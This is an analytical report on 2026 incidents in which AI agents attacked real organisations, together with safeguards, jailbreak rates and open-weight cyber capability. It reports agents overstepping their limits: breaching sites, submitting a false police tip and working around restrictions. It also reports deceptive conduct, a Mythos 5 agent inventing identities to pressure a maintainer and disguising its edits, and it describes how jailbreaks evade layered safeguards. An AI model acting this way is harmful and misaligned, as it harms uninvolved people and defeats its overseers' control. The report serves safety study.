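Models from three developers attacked real organisations when testers told them to break in somewhere and accidentally left a route to the internet. In Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, an Irregular spokesperson attributes Google's case to the same issue that affected the other developers. The cases are therefore better evidence of how the models behave in these conditions than of a separate containment failure at each company, for which they are poor evidence.

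### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated attacks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the developers' hacking filters were switched off. In 10 of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, by AISI's count.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut down every run within an hour.

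Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and the other two came from a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol. Such actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the other five models' 44 combined runs. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. That agent's behaviour may therefore have raised the count for Mythos 5.

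The instructions also contributed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training would need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. But agents also acted against outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

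### Cases outside hacking tests

In June, OpenAI agents that had not been instructed to attack anything broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not reach individual medical records, and that the government learned of the breach almost three months later. The breach happened during internal training and evaluation rather than in a hacking exercise, according to *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI admitted that it had responded badly.

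SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI knew about the episode but had not made it public. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

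On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a series of milder incidents on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not specifically prohibit submitting forms.

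The Philadelphia crime website marked Claude's false murder tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Other actions in Anthropic's report included exploiting basic coding flaws and getting around fees. Some involved US government sites, including the White House's. Anthropic called the practical effects minimal. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), it described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task.

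### What the models were able to do

The victims in these incidents were real companies with real data, which removes one doubt about simulated attacks. But the skill involved varied greatly. In the cases Anthropic first disclosed, Claude exploited weak passwords and other basic security flaws, while Gemini guessed passwords or found them. Submitting a false tip takes almost no skill.

The Hugging Face intrusion is much stronger evidence of capability. The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws, and Hugging Face, unlike AISI's Zero Energy network, had staff defending its systems. The staff discovered the breach only after the agents had gained extensive access. Still, the agents began with login details that others had left public. Hundreds of agents also pooled their discoveries over several days, so a single run of either model might have achieved far less.

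The incidents are weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary use. Most took place in tests whose purpose was to break into something, with the usual filters switched off. Both OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that the protections on their public products would have caught or blocked the attacks. A customer who asks for a spreadsheet also gives a model no reason to look for a way into another company's network, though the Australian case and the false tip show that models can exceed their limits without being told to attack anything.

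The missing filters do not fully excuse the models' behaviour, because Anthropic's models had still been through safety training. The cases therefore tested whether that training would work without other protections.

### Mistake or misalignment

At first Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated. An IBM engineer similarly blamed a lack of proper rules, saying, "This is not evil AI." In September Anthropic changed its view, having decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

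In its most telling experiment, researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the real internet but interpreted the same evidence differently once it had begun an attack.

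The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so but did not significantly change what it did. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Clearer instructions would therefore have helped but would not have been reliable over a run of many hours.

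Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning that justified carrying on. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they had done. In AISI's case, however, Mythos 5 did try to disguise its activity. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term that fits a model that pursues the literal task and ignores limits a person would take for granted.

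Tests designed to find sabotage can miss this sort of overreach. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. A model could pass that test without faking good behaviour and still attack a stranger's server to finish its work.

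### Follow-up tests of propensity

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with an off-limits target as a trap. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in about 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test, an automated reviewer blocked one of Astra's actions during office work, and Astra never tried to get around the decision. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so a lack of skill cannot explain its restraint.

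Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models attacked only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had also said this during the original incident, when its surroundings were real, so the test cannot show whether the newer models would stop on the real internet.

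In AISI's September simulations, Astra acted outside its scope more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is compatible with Astra passing OpenAI's trap test. OpenAI modelled the test on a known incident and had used the lessons of that incident in preparing Astra, but training against one kind of overreach may not prevent others. OpenAI's claim is also mainly about explicit restrictions, whereas many real limits are unstated, as AISI's own incident showed.

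A more capable model can also overstep more often even if it is less likely to take each opportunity. Suppose an older model notices one forbidden shortcut per task and takes it 20% of the time, while a newer model notices three and takes each 10% of the time. The newer model then oversteps on about 27% of tasks (1 − 0.9^3). These numbers are invented, and the results might instead differ because the two organisations defined a model's scope differently. OpenAI's test is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat something like the Hugging Face attack, but not that it keeps within its limits generally.

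### How often it happens in everyday use

The published counts have very different denominators, so their rates are not comparable.

| What the count covers | Cases found | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search of hacking tests | 6 runs, in three incidents | 141,006 runs |
| Anthropic's wider search of tests, training and other records | 7 runs, in four incidents | About 481 million transcripts |
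| AISI's hacking test | 10 runs | 122 runs |
| Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview for attempts to get around restrictions | Below 0.01% | Completions (single responses by the model) |

Taken at face value, the incident rate is about 1 in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's first search and 1 in 12 at AISI. Every AISI run had an open internet connection. Anthropic's search covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but many of them may have offered no real opportunity to attack an outsider. To measure how prone a model is to overstep, a developer would have to count the occasions on which it could have done so, and nobody has published that count.

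The results of a search also depend heavily on what investigators look for. In the wider search, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reported no further case as severe as the four. Less than three weeks later, it discovered the false police tip. The tip was too minor to count by that standard, but the police considered it serious.

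*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, gives an upper limit of 0.01% of completions for attempts to get around restrictions, and a rate below 0.0002% for unauthorised data transfers. These rates look tiny partly because they are measured per completion, and an agent produces many completions in one job. If the true rate of attempts to get around restrictions were 0.01% and a job took 200 completions, about 2% of jobs would include at least one attempt. The real share could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit. It could also be higher if the monitor missed cases, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

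Another method, from OpenAI, looks for signs in real conversations that a model has failed its user. A reasoning model reads each exchange and interprets the user's reactions, including signals the user may not have meant to give. This can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. It is less suited to agents that work unattended for hours, and it would probably miss harm to people outside the conversation. For example, the Philadelphia police were not using Claude, so no conversation would have contained their complaint.

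There is some evidence that models exceed their limits in everyday work. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after it took unwanted actions, and METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across the major developers. METR has proposed that companies log all such cases systematically and investigate the most serious in depth (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). After Anthropic's October report, White House officials said that notifying the government of security incidents was "not optional". A reporting rule would make the record more complete, but companies can report only what they notice, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip.

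## How safeguards, restricted access and open weights change the danger

GPT-6.2 Astra had no cyber safeguards when it broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the public launch. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter protections and that wider access requires an extra security review, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026).

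The test result and the reply can both be true, because a Critical rating describes the model alone, while customers use it with filters, account rules and monitoring. The danger to the public depends on how well those protections work and whether an attacker can get a similar model without them.

### The layers between a user and the model

As a first layer of safeguards, OpenAI trains Astra to refuse requests such as building an exploit for an unknown browser flaw. For accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, the model also refuses some requests it would accept from other users.

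Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, so they can stop a request that the model has wrongly accepted. Some also read the model's internal activity, which can reveal a harmful request that the wording hides. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, and its staff investigate and ban users afterwards.

OpenAI also monitors Astra itself, checking its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour whenever a customer has it use software tools. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, the monitor can pause a task and ask the user to review the next step. When a customer's own software is running the model, the task stops instead.

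The last layer is vetted access. Android Central reported that, at launch, Astra would help ordinary customers with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not with creating exploits. A small group of testers could use Astra's advanced hacking skills first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

All these checks also hinder honest users. To use invented numbers, suppose customers make ten million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 malicious requests and almost 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to security. Anthropic changed the biology safeguards on its public model Claude Fable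 5 to reduce false alarms substantially, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Vetted access reduces this problem, because a company can keep strict filters for the public and relax them for defenders it has checked.

### How well the layers hold

In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, which OpenAI attributes to new training methods.

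OpenAI filled the test with hostile requests, whereas most real requests are harmless, so the 8.5% figure does not measure how much of Astra's use is misuse. If 8.5% of the 1,000 malicious requests in the invented example got past the model, that would be 85 out of ten million requests. Filters might then stop most of these, and some of the remaining answers might be wrong or useless.

An attacker who keeps trying can have a better than 8.5% chance of getting help. Over ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%, though a company may ban the account after the first few. A skilled attacker might also find an approach that OpenAI's test did not include. OpenAI cautions in its system card for Astra that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies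 to tests of refusals.

Outside testers have had more success than those percentages might suggest. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

However, the jailbreaks had become harder to find. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

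Needing seven hours of expert work to find a jailbreak would stop most casual users but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. An attacker who finds a jailbreak can also share it, so how quickly a company notices and fixes the weakness matters as much as how long it takes to find. OpenAI has a team working around the clock on new findings. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search too, hours of human effort will become a less useful measure of protection.

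More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In a public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its defences. Companies had concentrated on biology, and the institute often found it much easier to get other harmful requests through. The seven-hour result therefore may not have applied to hacking, though the institute's finding predates the cyber safeguards that OpenAI built for Astra.

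The layers can also fail together. If filters stopped 95% of the 85 requests that got past the model, only about four would remain. This assumes that requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filters, which is unsafe to assume because the institute's jailbreaks defeated whole systems. Attackers can also evade account checks, and some of the attackers in autumn 2026 did so by buying access from illegal resellers.

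### What the companies did when models became dangerous

The clearest setback for OpenAI was delay. It paused training for two weeks and used the time to strengthen the isolation of its training systems, expand monitoring and raise its alignment standards. When the largest run restarted in late August, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI paused training partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company with no framework might have done the same. The framework had a clearer effect on Astra's release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level, and limited the most dangerous functions to approved users. It had followed a similar course in June 2025, when, by its own August 2026 account, it planned stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High level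 for biology.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for longer, though no threshold in its policy required it to. On 9 June, two months after announcing that model, it released two versions of a successor: Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind.

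Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 drops some restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Samaa TV's *Claude Fable 5* explains that when a Fable 5 user makes certain sensitive requests, the system passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This limits attackers to the older model's help while still giving honest users an answer. The protection depends on how well the system recognises which requests to redirect.

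By September, Google was also keeping its most capable hacking configuration under separate access rules, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. This practice lets companies sell a dangerous model widely without giving every customer its full abilities. None of the frameworks compared earlier requires a company to divide its product in exactly this way.

### Open weights as a way round the limits

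Almost all these protections disappear once people can download a model's parameters and run it on their own computers. An open-weight model with the same capabilities as Astra would therefore let attackers use the ones OpenAI tries to withhold.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open models trail closed ones at hacking by comparing two Chinese open models with earlier closed models that performed about as well.

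| Open model | Type of test | Closest closed model | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

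AISI puts the best open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats its results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and refusals had little effect on GLM-5.2's results.

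Open models were also cheaper to run. At the prices AISI used, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although each would probably make less progress.

In July the British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was well behind the best American models.

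| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Chrome flaws through which the model took full control (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did finish The Last Ones, a test no model had finished before April, in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It averaged 17 steps, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16, which puts it about five months behind on that test.

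The comparison may understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker without special access might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the parameters under a custom licence. A licence does little to stop people who are already willing to break the law.

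Open weights help defenders too. Organisations can run these models without sending private data to a supplier, and researchers can study them in ways they can't study closed ones. Hugging Face used open-weight models while defending itself against OpenAI's agents. A ban would take these uses away from law-abiding organisations while leaving existing copies in circulation.

Developers can make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked well for models of proteins and did little harm to their useful abilities, but that further training might undo it. The method may also suit biology better than hacking, because much hacking skill comes from programming knowledge that developers want their models to have.

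### When an open model might match Astra

If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, between early January and early April 2027. An open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, between mid-March and mid-June. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between early March and early July 2027.

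Official forecasts are similar. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June 2026 that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh forecast comparable open models during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. His wording allows for much more delay than that lag implies, which seems wise.

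The lag may turn out longer because AISI measured it against closed models released before the largest jumps in ability. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were catching up with models from February 2026 or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above the previous trend, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control through any of the 41 Chrome flaws. Building complete exploits is central to the Critical definition, so the lag in the ability that matters most could be much longer than the single figure.

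A developer could also decide not to release such a model's parameters, or a government could forbid their release. But someone could steal a closed model's parameters instead of waiting for an open developer to catch up. Better software and more computing time could also make an open model stronger after its release.

Mythos Preview allows an earlier check on the forecast, since with the same lag an open equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026. Kimi K3 fell short in July, but that was just over three months after Mythos Preview appeared and before the forecast window opened, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the forecast.

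Even a short lag gives defenders some time. The UK AI Security Institute calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Defenders benefit only if they use it to fix their systems. OpenAI's 27 days gave it time to improve its own product, but the following months matter more to a hospital that needs to replace old equipment.

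### What limits the harm

A wider disagreement concerns how much effect a capable model has when anyone can use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and capable models to remain widely available. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They therefore want a range of defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

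Kapoor and Narayanan had developed the argument about slow change in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly, because mistakes can kill patients.

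Criminals have less reason than legitimate organisations to be careful about using AI. A gang can use an unreliable tool on 1,000 companies and ignore the failures, without asking a regulator or retraining its staff. Its victims may be slower to respond, because they need budgets, approval and planned shutdowns before they can replace an old system. The organisational limits that delay AI's benefits could therefore also increase its harms.

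The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. A narrower objection, which does not depend on forecasts about superintelligence, is that cheap automation removes the shortage of skilled labour that used to protect ordinary targets. The autumn attacks support this. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that the attackers' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The speed, scale and cost of using them had changed.

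An open model as capable as Astra would probably be a more immediate problem for computer security than for biosecurity. Hacking takes place on computers, where a model can try an exploit and see at once whether it worked. Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and much of hacking is easy to check. Making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and manual work, and a failed attempt can waste weeks. In the 2025 laboratory trial, most novices did not overcome those obstacles even with access to unrestricted models.

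Resilience can work against cheap attacks even if nobody can withdraw the model. In the earlier invented example, a successful attack on a small company earned $50,000, and AI cut the cost of an attempt from $5,000 to $200. An attacker previously needed a success rate above 10% to make a profit, but now needs one above only 0.4%. If the current rate is 2%, defenders would have to cut it by more than four-fifths to make such attacks unprofitable again. That would be hard, but many attacks begin in the same few ways. ITPro reports that among large organisations in the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services.

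The UK has begun to spend more on defence of this kind. In October it announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", £70 million for a centre to deal with exposed and vulnerable systems, and £40 million for a unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The NCSC also sent 110,000 warnings about the PHP flaws to British organisations. Kapoor and colleagues' point about slow organisations applies most strongly to these warnings, which help only if the recipients act on them. In early December, millions of people in Britain were still unable to use many online benefits services five days after a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to TRT Haber. The harm to them depended on how long the department took to recover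 as well as on how the attackers got in.
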